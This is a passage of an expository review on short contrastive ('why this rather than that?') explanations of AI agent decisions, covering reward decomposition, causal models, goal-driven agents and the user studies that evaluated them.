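# Short contrastive explanations of agent decisions for people in multi-agent settings

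## What a contrastive explanation is and what can make it minimal

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". It includes only what bears on the difference between what happened and a particular alternative. The idea comes from philosophy and psychology, and artificial intelligence researchers have adopted it to explain the choices of software agents, such as game-playing programs, schedulers and automated cars, to the people who deal with them. Many of these agents act among other agents, where a short answer is more welcome but also harder to get right, because a complete account of one decision could cover the aims and actions of everyone involved.

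Here, an agent is a system that observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as a probability for each action given the state. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a multi-agent setting, each agent has its own policy and reward, and what happens next depends on every agent's action. What an agent gets out of an action therefore also depends on what the others decide. This dependence is important for explanation, and *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework on it.

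The person who asks for an explanation may be an observer or a participant. An observer watches the agents and wants to understand or predict them, like an engineer looking into a fault. A participant has to act alongside the agents or live with what they decide, like a player in the same game or a nurse whose shifts a program has assigned. A correct understanding of the agents can be enough for an observer, but a participant needs something to act on, or a reason to accept a result that suits somebody else better. An explanation that serves an observer may well fail a participant, so it matters which of them an experiment recruits.

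### Fact and foil

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses a famine in India. A peasant may attribute it to the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not stocking enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries. Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil, and these terms are still used. A good explanation can become irrelevant when the foil changes, even if the fact stays the same.

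The psychologist Denis Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question contains a stated or implied "rather than". Whatever the fact and the foil have in common is treated as background. For example, the war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for the atomic bombing of 1945, but it does not explain why the Americans dropped the bomb rather than continue fighting by conventional means, because they were at war in either case.

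Lipton's own rule, the difference condition, is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He reached it through a disagreement with another philosopher, David Lewis, about why Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. Lewis's answer was that Monash had invited him, and that this invitation would not have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford. Lipton objected that the Monash invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had invited Lewis too, though it would then not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Similarly, if an agent would have collected ten coins by either of two routes, the coins helped cause its choice but don't explain why it took one route rather than the other.

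Lipton left several problems open, and two of them come up routinely in explaining agents. First, fact and foil seldom differ in only one respect, and the differences may have opposing effects, so the explainer has to decide how many of them an explanation needs. Second, his rule is easy to apply only when both cases occurred, as with two years' harvests. An agent's foil is usually an action it never took, so the explainer has to calculate or simulate its outcome.

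People ask contrastive questions mainly because something surprised them or because they want a picture of the other party that is stable enough for prediction and control, according to Miller (2017). His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveys more than 250 publications and did much to bring this literature to computer scientists. The foil is usually what the questioner expected, so it shows the explainer what the questioner has misunderstood. It also saves the explainer work, since they need not know every cause of the fact. Miller notes that explainers may also want to persuade, and that a less likely explanation may convince better than the true one. An explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the decision.

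Not everyone accepts that why-questions are always contrastive, or that contrastive ones are special. Miller reports the view that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole causal chain. Another criticism, which Lipton associates with the philosopher Temple, is that one can explain the fact and then note that it ruled out the foil. Lipton replies that whatever explains why Johnson rather than Christie won a race would then also explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. But if Johnson and Williams are both high-altitude specialists, a race's high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams. That reply seems right, but the builder of an explanation system needs only the weaker claim that when people do have an alternative in mind, an answer that ignores it will tend to be too long and may miss the point.

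People often leave the foil unsaid, so listeners have to guess it. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered that that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners guess the intended foil. Two hundred people in the United States read fifteen short vignettes, in some of which Sally opens a window. One group picked the alternative they thought someone had in mind when asking "Why did Sally open the window?" Other groups judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for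 what could happen next. These judgements overlap heavily, so the exact margins deserve little weight, but the same judgement also ranked first in a separate analysis of the individual choices.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two small models matched it in 6 and 5, about what random guessing among three options would give. The models' choices of foil also did not consistently fit their own judgements of what could have happened. A system that guesses the foil will therefore sometimes address the wrong alternative, as Sutton did, so it is safer to let the person name it. Using "rather than not doing it" as a default helps little, because a proper answer to that question has to list all the causes, as Miller notes, following Lipton.

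### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Suppose a program labels a picture as a crow. A full explanation, meaning all the reasons a method gives when nobody names a foil (an alternative to compare with), might list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why the program said crow rather than magpie already knows that the animal is a bird, so *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) recommends pointing to what is different, such as the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, if the bird had had white patches on its wings, the program would have called it a magpie.

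The crow example shows why people confuse counterfactuals with foils, since both answers draw on the white colouring. A counterfactual, in the sense used in theories of causation, removes a cause and follows the consequences, whereas a foil is an imagined outcome that is compared with the real one to find which causes separate them. Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" are counterfactual and never make the difference between fact and foil explicit. He grants that this step may be trivial as an algorithm, but thinks it is crucial for the person, who otherwise has to make the comparison.

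The literature does not consistently distinguish "contrastive" from "counterfactual", so a reader has to check definitions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use "contrastive reason" for a set of input features that can flip a prediction when they change, which is a counterfactual explanation in this report's terms. A revision of Miller's formal definition has both words in its title, *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023). Miller himself calls "why this rather than that?" a counterfactual question to distinguish it from "why this now, but that last time?", where both events happened. When he wrote, he knew of no work in artificial intelligence on the second kind of question.

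A method can also use a counterfactual calculation to give a contrastive answer. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for nurses' rosters. (Its "policies" are norms that the scheduler should respect, not rules for choosing actions.) Breaking a norm adds penalty points. Staffing a night shift with one nurse when it needs at least three adds 7, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. When someone questions an assignment, the program constructs the world without that assignment and checks it for penalties. The answer then takes the form "the program gave her this shift because otherwise the ward would have been short of staff."

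### Sufficient, smallest and subset-minimal

Naming a foil shortens an explanation before anyone tries to minimise it. A toy table in Miller's survey describes bees and flies by five features. Both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so only the stinger and the number of wings can explain why an insect is a bee rather than a fly. Within that table, either feature is enough to tell them apart, so the explanation can omit the other. Omitting it is a separate step that requires a test of when the remaining reasons are enough.

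A set of reasons is sufficient if it passes the method's test for justifying the fact over the foil. For programs that classify inputs, the strictest test that Bassan and colleagues consider requires the prediction to stay the same when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all the others take any values. In symbols, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z, where x is the actual input. Methods for agents use other tests, and two explanations of the same length may have passed very different ones.

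"Minimal" can then mean two things. A smallest explanation is a sufficient one with the fewest possible reasons. A subset-minimal explanation is a sufficient one that stops being sufficient if any reason is removed. Suppose that reasons must add up to at least 10, and that the available ones weigh 11, 6 and 5. The set {11} is a smallest explanation because it is sufficient with only one reason. The set {6, 5} is also sufficient, but neither reason is sufficient alone, so the set is subset-minimal but not smallest. Every smallest explanation is also subset-minimal. The threshold of 10 can represent the combined weight of everything that favours the foil. This is one way to handle Lipton's differences that pull against each other, because the explanation then gives just enough reasons for the fact to outweigh everything on the other side.

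The resulting set depends on the search. A common procedure, described in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), starts with all the reasons and goes through them one at a time, removing each one if those left are still sufficient. With 11, 6 and 5, testing the 11 first removes it and leaves {6, 5}, while testing the 5 and the 6 first removes both and leaves {11}.

When reasons simply add up, taking the heaviest first until their total reaches the threshold gives a smallest sufficient set, since no other set of the same size can total more. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study the same problem for prediction models that add up a contribution from each input. If each input can take only a few fixed values, a computer can find the smallest sufficient set efficiently. If the contributions come from neural networks with continuous inputs, the problem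 is intractable under standard assumptions, because even the lowest value that one contribution could take is hard to compute. For a single decision tree, which isn't additive, finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast on all cases), according to the survey of earlier results in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. A subset-minimal set for a tree is easy to find, which makes it tempting to compute that instead and call it "minimal".

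Researchers commonly assume that smaller explanations are better, and Miller's survey partly supports this. It reports that people usually pick one or two causes out of many, and that they find explanations with fewer causes more believable. But this evidence is about how people explain things to each other, so it does not show that a program's shortest list of reasons is the most useful one. Counting reasons does not measure how hard each one is to understand, and in experiments contrastive explanations have not always helped people decide.

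### What the other agents would have done

All of this assumes that we can assign a value to the foil. Suppose an automated car on a motorway changes lanes as another car merges from the slip road. Changing lanes carries a penalty of 3 for lost time and effort, and the passenger asks why the car did not stay in its lane. If the merging driver had still done exactly what he did, the cars would have collided, and staying would have carried a penalty of 10. If he had seen the car staying and yielded, the penalty would have been only 2.

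If others' actions are held fixed, the comparison is 3 for moving against 10 for staying, and "it moved to avoid a collision" is a sufficient reason. If others respond, the comparison is 3 against 2. Staying would have caused no collision and would have been the better choice, so the car either had some other reason for moving or chose badly.

Real forecasts lie in between. If the merging driver yields with probability p, the expected penalty for staying is 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p. This exceeds the lane change's penalty of 3 when p is below 7/8. So the lane change can be the right choice even when the other driver would probably have yielded, but the reason is then the risk that he would not have. A passenger who hears only "to avoid a collision" will think the crash was more certain than it was.

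Orner and colleagues define the expected utility of an action by this kind of average, taken over what the other agents would do under their policies, or under the policies the analyst assumes they have. Assuming policies is the difficult part, because an explanation that lets others respond needs a model of them and can be no better than that model. It also requires a choice of how far to look ahead, because when all agents move at once, nobody can react to the foil before the next turn. Holding others fixed requires only a record of what they did. This is reasonable when the foil would have come too late for anyone to notice, but misleading when it would have changed everyone's behaviour.

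Faithfulness is a separate question, because an explanation can accurately report how an agent decided even when the decision rested on a false assumption. If the automated car's planning assumed that the merging driver would keep his course, then "to avoid a collision" is a faithful report of how the car decided, even if the driver would have yielded and the move was unnecessary. An engineer would want to know about the assumption, while a passenger who is wondering whether to override the car next time needs to know that it was wrong.

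### Decisions made for several people at once

Sometimes the puzzling choice is a decision a system has made for a whole group. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) proposed xMASE, a research programme for explaining such decisions, in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*. They observe that most work on explaining AI concerns systems with an agreed goal, such as classifying images correctly. In a joint decision, the person may not know the goal, because it depends on other people's preferences and on how the system balances them. Those preferences conflict, so some people will be unhappy with the result. Kraus and colleagues therefore make the user's satisfaction the aim of explanation, taking fairness, envy and privacy into account.

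In one example from Kraus and colleagues, a ride-sharing app offers Bob a taxi shared with Alice. The trip will take 30 minutes and cost him $25, and the taxi will drop Alice off first. They list several things the app could say, and it helps to sort them by foil. If Bob asks why Alice gets out first instead of him, the app can say that her stop adds 5 minutes to his trip, while his would add 15 to hers. If he asks why he should share instead of riding alone, the relevant fact is that he saves $10. The app could also say that Alice teaches at 8 and would otherwise be late, which is a good reason for the order of the stops but reveals private information about her.

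Their timetable example shows the conflict with privacy more clearly. Alice and Bob each need four hours in the same classroom on the same day, and they cannot teach in parallel. Alice can teach from 8 to 2 and Bob from 9 to 4. Bob would like to finish by 3, but the system gives him 12 to 4. Together they need all eight hours between 8 and 4, so every workable timetable has Bob teaching until 4. The shortest informative answer to "why until 4 rather than until 3?" is that Alice cannot teach after 2. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the system should tell Bob this if the two are friends, and whether it should if they are new to the school and have never met. The system could instead say that no other timetable was possible, which is true and just as short, but Bob would have to take it on trust.

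To choose among such answers, they suggest that the system generate candidate explanations and then use a trained model to predict which one will most satisfy the particular user. They would also like systems to hold a dialogue, so that users can steer it towards what bothers them. They expect the training data to be hard to collect, because an explanation that works for one decision may be useless for the next. For example, telling Alice that she saves $10 is no good if the ride saves her only time. They assume that the system gives only true explanations, but the most satisfying true explanation may not give the reason that weighed most in the decision. They list the ethics of concealing information among the open questions. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. According to Orner and colleagues, most of the studies that followed dealt with agents that cooperate, where nobody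 has to explain why one party lost out to another.

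## Strategy-game agents: the fewest reward components that justify a move

An agent that plays a strategy game usually picks the action with the highest expected score, but the scores alone don't explain why it chose one move over another. In a racing game, for example, they don't show whether the agent swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split the expected score by kind of reward, then look for the fewest kinds that justify the choice.

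The expected score is called the Q-value, written Q(s, a). It is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less. In many games the reward is already a sum of different things. OpenAI's agent for the battle game Dota 2, for instance, learned from more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth. Normally only the sum reaches the agent. Under reward decomposition, the agent receives each type c separately and learns a value Q_c(s, a) for it. These values add up to the total:

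Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so its goal stays the same. To explain why it chose a (the fact) rather than b (the foil), a program subtracts one set of values from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Δ_c is a reason for a when it is positive and for b when it is negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of Δ_c values a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart, one bar per reward type. The person can name any available action as the foil.

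### The minimal sufficient explanation

Suppose an agent attacks instead of defending. Attacking scores 12 points higher than defending on damage to enemies, 7 higher on enemy bases destroyed and 2 higher on resources. It scores 9 lower on loss of allies, 5 lower on damage to the agent's own base and 1 lower on cost. Attacking scores 6 points higher overall, but a bar chart of the six differences does not make it obvious which ones matter.

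The disadvantages total d = 9 + 5 + 1 = 15. The positive part of the minimal sufficient explanation, MSX+, is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than d. Taking the largest first gives 12, which is too little, and then 12 + 7 = 19, which is enough. So MSX+ is {12, 7}, and the program can leave out resources. (Meeting schedulers can apply a similar threshold rule to people's preferences.)

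The person may then wonder why the agent needed both advantages. Removing the weaker one leaves v = 19 − 7 = 12. The negative part, MSX−, is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v. The 9 alone is too small, but 9 + 5 = 14 is enough, so MSX− is {9, 5}. The explanation now has four reasons instead of six: the agent attacked because the damage to enemies and the destroyed bases together outweighed all the disadvantages combined, and neither alone would have outweighed even the loss of allies and the damage to its own base together.

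How much this shortens the explanation varies. If the advantages only just outweigh the disadvantages, the explanation may need all of them. If there are no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty, meaning that the chosen action is better on every count. Their formula doesn't quite give this result, because it requires a sum greater than d, and in this case both d and the sum of an empty set are zero. A program therefore has to handle this case separately.

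Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a stricter test in 2009. It assumes that every omitted reason has its lowest possible value, which makes the explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages the agent actually predicted, because its preference rests on those. This seems right for explaining the agent's choice, but the explanation is then sufficient only if one accepts the agent's predictions.

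### Whether the components mean what they seem to mean

The components are faithful in one sense, because their sum decides the action, but how well each one forecasts reward depends on how the agent learned it. A popular method called HRA trains each component as if the agent will pursue only that type of reward from then on. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world, the agent stopped right below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The "gold" component counted gold the agent could still collect, and the "treasure" component counted the treasure it could still take, so their sum was highest for walking into the wall, which earned neither.

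Another method, SARSA, learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, which includes random moves made to explore. Its components therefore include the effects of blunders that the trained agent no longer makes. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the highest total value in the next state, then update every component as if the agent will take that action. They proved that each component converges to its correct value if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover the neural networks that large games need.

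### Reward bars in front of non-experts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They built a simplified strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants each turn. The quadrants held forts, tanks, towns and cities, some of them friendly. The agent learned six types of reward, one for damaging and one for destroying each kind of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities).

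One group saw only the game. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. A third saw the game with reward bars, and a fourth saw it with both maps and bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move and then saw the actual move with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

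The group with both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for hurting its friends even when it attacked enemies. The agent had learned with SARSA, and it expected these penalties because of random attacks on friends during training. These eight non-experts had spotted the flaw that Juozapaitis and colleagues warn about.

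Nobody, however, became noticeably better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, and the best aid varied from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly. At three others, the group with both aids did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, people could predict correctly just by guessing that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, but those with both aids tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both aids also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. But having fewer aids could also hurt, as at one decision where the agent's own health was crucial and everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly.

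The overload is a reason to show fewer bars. However, participants saw all the bars for every action, not a minimal sufficient explanation, so the experiment did not test whether a shorter list would have worked better.

### Adding summaries and videos

Bars explain one decision, but a person may want to know how an agent behaves in general. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines the bars with a policy summary, a selection of situations that shows what an agent tends to do. The selection method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks situations where the choice of action greatly affects the expected score. The study used a motorway simulation with 127 people and the arcade game Pacman with 159. Participants had to work out which rewards most influenced an agent's choices, for example whether speed counted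 for more than staying in the right-hand lane.

Reward bars improved the answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain. The addition may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw both bars and HIGHLIGHTS were right 55% of the time, against 44% for people who saw bars in randomly chosen situations, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Septon and colleagues suspect that the bars were too well suited to a task about priorities, since they show almost exactly what participants were asked to identify. Their agents learned with HRA, so the bars may have shown what drove a choice but predicted its results poorly.

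Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of the foil to the bars. Their program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy for a few more steps, and shows the result next to what actually happened. Among 115 people, those who saw bars and videos identified 64% of the agents' preferences correctly, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for videos alone and 31% for a plain summary. A second study with 49 people found nearly the same pattern, but 53% of them ranked the combination last and one called it too confusing, so people's preference for less was a poor guide to what helped them.

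### Shortening a causal chain instead

Reward components show what the agent expects to gain from a move, but not how the move would lead to that gain. Someone who asks why an agent built a supply depot may not see what depots have to do with winning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain moves with a chain of causes. Their action influence model is a graph in which each arrow shows one variable influencing another and is tied to an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks influence the number of allied units only when the agent trains units. A person has to draw the arrows, and the program then learns the strength of each influence from recorded play.

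A complete explanation of an action lists every variable on the chain from its immediate effect to the reward. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the immediate effect, the variables that lead directly to the reward, and the reward variables. For example, if an action changes A, which leads to B, then C, then D, then the reward, the explanation keeps A, D and the reward. Explanation length here is the number of variables. Unlike the minimal sufficient explanation, this method doesn't test whether the remaining variables justify the action. It always removes the variables in the middle of the chain, so the result may not be a smallest explanation or even a subset-minimal one.

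To answer a "why not?" question, the program works out the conditions under which the model would have favoured the foil (the action the person asked about), and keeps only what differs from the actual situation. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot, and the person asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model would have favoured barracks if it had three. The program answers that building a depot is more desirable because the agent wants more depots, and its goal is to destroy units and buildings. This answer leaves out both numbers, although "it would have built barracks if it had had three depots" would be just as short and more useful.

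Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Participants watched five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it did or did not take an action. Then they watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move. They got two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so the maximum was 16.

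| What participants saw | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| Video without explanations | 8.53 |

Participants given the ordinary causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given the video alone (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so those two groups had learned very little. Participants also rated the causal explanations higher than the list for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

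This is fair evidence that causal explanations helped observers predict an agent. The evidence that shorter explanations help more is weaker, because the detailed version did not score significantly lower than the ordinary one (p = 0.735). Participants also saw the relevant part of the graph next to the text. The scores do not isolate the effect of naming a foil, because participants chose their own mix of "why?" and "why not?" questions.

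A fixed cut can also remove something that people care about. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents. Most mentioned a future action that the current one would make possible, such as training marines in order to attack. A minimally complete explanation lists variables and omits such later actions. The participants had just been asked to predict the agent's next action, which may have led them to think about future actions. Still, a revised method that names the later action did better than two baselines in a follow-up study with 90 people.

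### Somebody has to choose the components

Reward decomposition needs an agent and a reward function designed for it, as *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out. The choice of components also affects which explanation is smallest. In the attack example, suppose the designer splits the 12 points for damage to enemies into 6 for tanks and 6 for forts. The two largest advantages, 7 and 6, no longer outweigh the 15 points of disadvantages, so the smallest explanation needs three advantages instead of two. If the designer instead merges the 7 for destroyed bases with the −5 for damage to the agent's own base, the disadvantages fall to 10 and the 12 alone outweighs them. The agent and its decision are the same in all three cases, so explanation lengths are only comparable between methods that divide up the reward in the same way.

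Language models could do some of this work. *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a model to rewrite a reward function's code as separate components and name them. This helps only if the reward has parts. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), the agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game that researchers built on StarCraft II, and gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so its reward has no components to separate.

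Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, get around this by having the agent predict features of the future other than reward. For Tug of War they chose 17, such as how much damage each type of unit will do to each base. A neural network turns these predictions into a Q-value, so the differences between predictions no longer add up to the difference in Q-value. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate how much each feature contributes to that difference as the predictions move gradually from those for the foil to those for the fact. These contributions do add up to it, so the rule for minimal sufficient explanations can be applied to them. The agent won nearly all its games against its training opponent, so making it explainable did not weaken it here. People still had to choose the features, which Lin and colleagues argue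 is worth the effort where good explanations matter. They did not test the explanations on users.

### Opponents hidden in the values

When an agent learns the value of a foil by playing, that value already includes opponents' reactions, but only those of the opponents it trained against. Suppose that in 80% of similar training games the opponent left a lane open, and attacking did 20 points better than defending on damage to enemies. In the other 20% the opponent guarded the lane, and attacking did 20 points worse. The average difference is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12, the figure in the example above. Against an opponent who always guards the lane, the difference should be −20, and attacking would lose to defending by 26 points overall. But the bar will still show 12 unless the agent can tell which kind of opponent it faces.

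Lin and colleagues describe a game that their agent lost to an opponent it had not trained against. The opponent launched a large attack in the bottom lane, and the agent bought only one building there, though it could afford a defence. The researchers compared this move with one that put more buildings in the bottom lane. The explanation showed that the agent valued future damage in the top lane more than the defence. It had probably never lost to such an attack in training, so it underrated the danger. The explanation was faithful and helped the researchers find the fault. But they had to work out for themselves that the unfamiliar opponent mattered, and a player relying on the agent's advice would have heard only about the top lane.

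The causal graph of Madumal and colleagues has nearly the same gap. Its nine variables, as listed in the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), include the enemy's location and the units and buildings destroyed, but nothing about what the enemy is building or planning. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also object in *CausalXRL* that, in games with many units, tying each arrow in the graph to an action mostly yields facts that anyone can see by watching, such as that attacking units damage the enemy's base.

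Zhang and colleagues instead learn a graph that links the numbers of each type of unit on both sides. For a small strategy game called MicroRTS, it can show that building barracks leads to more ranged units, which reduce the enemy's heavy units. They asked eight experienced players to predict what would happen next in a game. All eight were right when they had the graph, and four were right when they had a list of feature importance scores instead. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say that the graph models the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. It is therefore somewhat less faithful to the agent than reward components are, but it shows the enemy's side. Because the graph is learned from recorded games, it too describes the opponents in those games, and a new opponent may fight differently.

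## Goal-driven agents: keeping only the reasons that separate two actions

Many robots and software assistants follow plans written by a programmer instead of learning a value for each action. Those plans specify what each action is for and when the agent may take it. A widely used design for such agents is belief-desire-intention, or BDI. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. Its desires are the goals it might pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The design is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning.

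People explain each other's behaviour in similar terms. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, they cite beliefs, desires and "valuings" (what someone likes or prefers). In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues therefore developed a program that explains a BDI agent's actions with these kinds of reasons. An explanation's length here is the number of reasons it gives.

### From six reasons to two

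The program needs a goal-plan tree, which shows how an agent can achieve a goal. The end points of the tree are actions. Every other node is a goal with several branches, and the agent has to either complete all of them or choose one. Options can have conditions. In the running example, an agent wants coffee and has three options:

- Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. The agent first gets a card, either its own (if it has one) or a colleague's (if a colleague is around to lend it). Then it goes to the kitchen and uses the machine.
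- Get coffee in Ann's office, if Ann is in. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and uses her machine.
- Get coffee from the shop, if the agent has money. The agent goes there, pays and collects the coffee.

Suppose the agent gets its own card and makes coffee in the kitchen. It had money, and a colleague could have lent it a card, but Ann was out. When someone asks why it got its own card, the program starts at that action and works its way up the tree. It collects the goals that the action served and the conditions that had to hold. Wherever the agent had a choice, the program also records why each of the other options lost, either because its condition failed or because the agent liked it less. The full explanation has six reasons:

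1. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the program to contrastive questions. The program finds the closest common ancestor of the agent's action and the foil, which is the lowest node in the tree that both branch off from. It drops the goals and conditions that both actions share, but keeps the reasons for the choice at that node. If the foil is getting a colleague's card, the node is "get a card". Reasons 1, 3, 4 and 6 belong higher up the tree, so only 2 and 5 remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

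The program also drops the conditions of everything the agent did before the action in question. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, reasoning that someone who asks about one action implies that nothing before it surprised them. That is a reasonable guess, though people sometimes notice an odd choice only when they see its consequences.

How much the filter removes depends on where the two actions diverge in the tree. Suppose the foil is going to Ann's office. The closest common ancestor is now the top of the tree, and under Winikoff's rules all six reasons remain. "Ann was not in her office" would be enough, but the program explains every rejected option at that fork and each later one, so its answer also mentions the shop and the colleague's card. Unlike the rule for reward components, the program does not test whether the remaining reasons are sufficient,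 so its answers may be neither smallest nor subset-minimal.

### When nobody names the foil

If the person asks only "why did you get your own card?", the program uses every valid foil. A valid foil is an action the agent could have started with instead, on another branch of some choice. Here the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The program works out the explanation for each foil and takes the union, so it omits a reason only if it is irrelevant to all of them.

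Taking the union is cautious because the answer covers whichever valid foil the person had in mind, but it makes the answer longer. In the coffee example, the union includes all six reasons, so the person gets the full explanation unless they name the foil.

Winikoff used 1,000 randomly generated trees to measure how much naming a foil shortens explanations. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches per goal, roughly like an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action and each of its valid foils, the program compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations. Once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed about the same however long the full one became. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller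 and one for a logistics system.

The flat median makes sense because a full explanation grows with every earlier action and every extra level above the choice, and the filter removes both. But we can learn little from a median about foils that branch off from the action near the top of the tree. In those cases, as with Ann's office, the filter may not shorten the explanation at all.

### Other people as beliefs

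The coffee agent depends on two other people, but the program never computes what they would have done. It treats Ann's absence and the colleague's availability as beliefs the agent held when it chose. The method therefore holds other people fixed at whatever the agent believed about them, and its explanation is faithful even if the agent was wrong about Ann.

Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* traces such beliefs back to events. In one example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Winikoff's filter would keep the belief that the fridge contained no beer. Ex-Plan finds the conditions that the foil's plan required and the actual plan did not, then searches the agent's log for the last event that made each one false. Here, that event is the robot finding the fridge empty.

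In another example, a robot cleans the kitchen because the dining room is crowded. Ex-Plan returns two unmet conditions for cleaning the dining room: being next on the robot's list and being free of people. Either unmet condition would have ruled out cleaning the dining room, and the robot had changed its list because of the crowd, so a minimal explanation would mention only the crowd. Ex-Plan also cannot explain a choice between two possible plans, whereas Winikoff's method can cite a preference. Davies and Esfandiari did not test their explanations on people.

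Neither method works out what would have followed from the foil. The nurse-scheduling program of Merhout and Inclezan does this by drawing up a new roster that includes the foil. When someone asks why Howard did not get the day shift on a certain date, the new roster gives his colleague Yanni a night shift against her wishes, and the program gives this as the reason. A filter on one agent's goals could not find such a side effect. But the search is limited to five seconds, and a note under the explanation warns that another roster might have hurt someone else instead. In a small survey, five of the 12 people wanted more information than this explanation gave.

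### Do people want the shorter answer?

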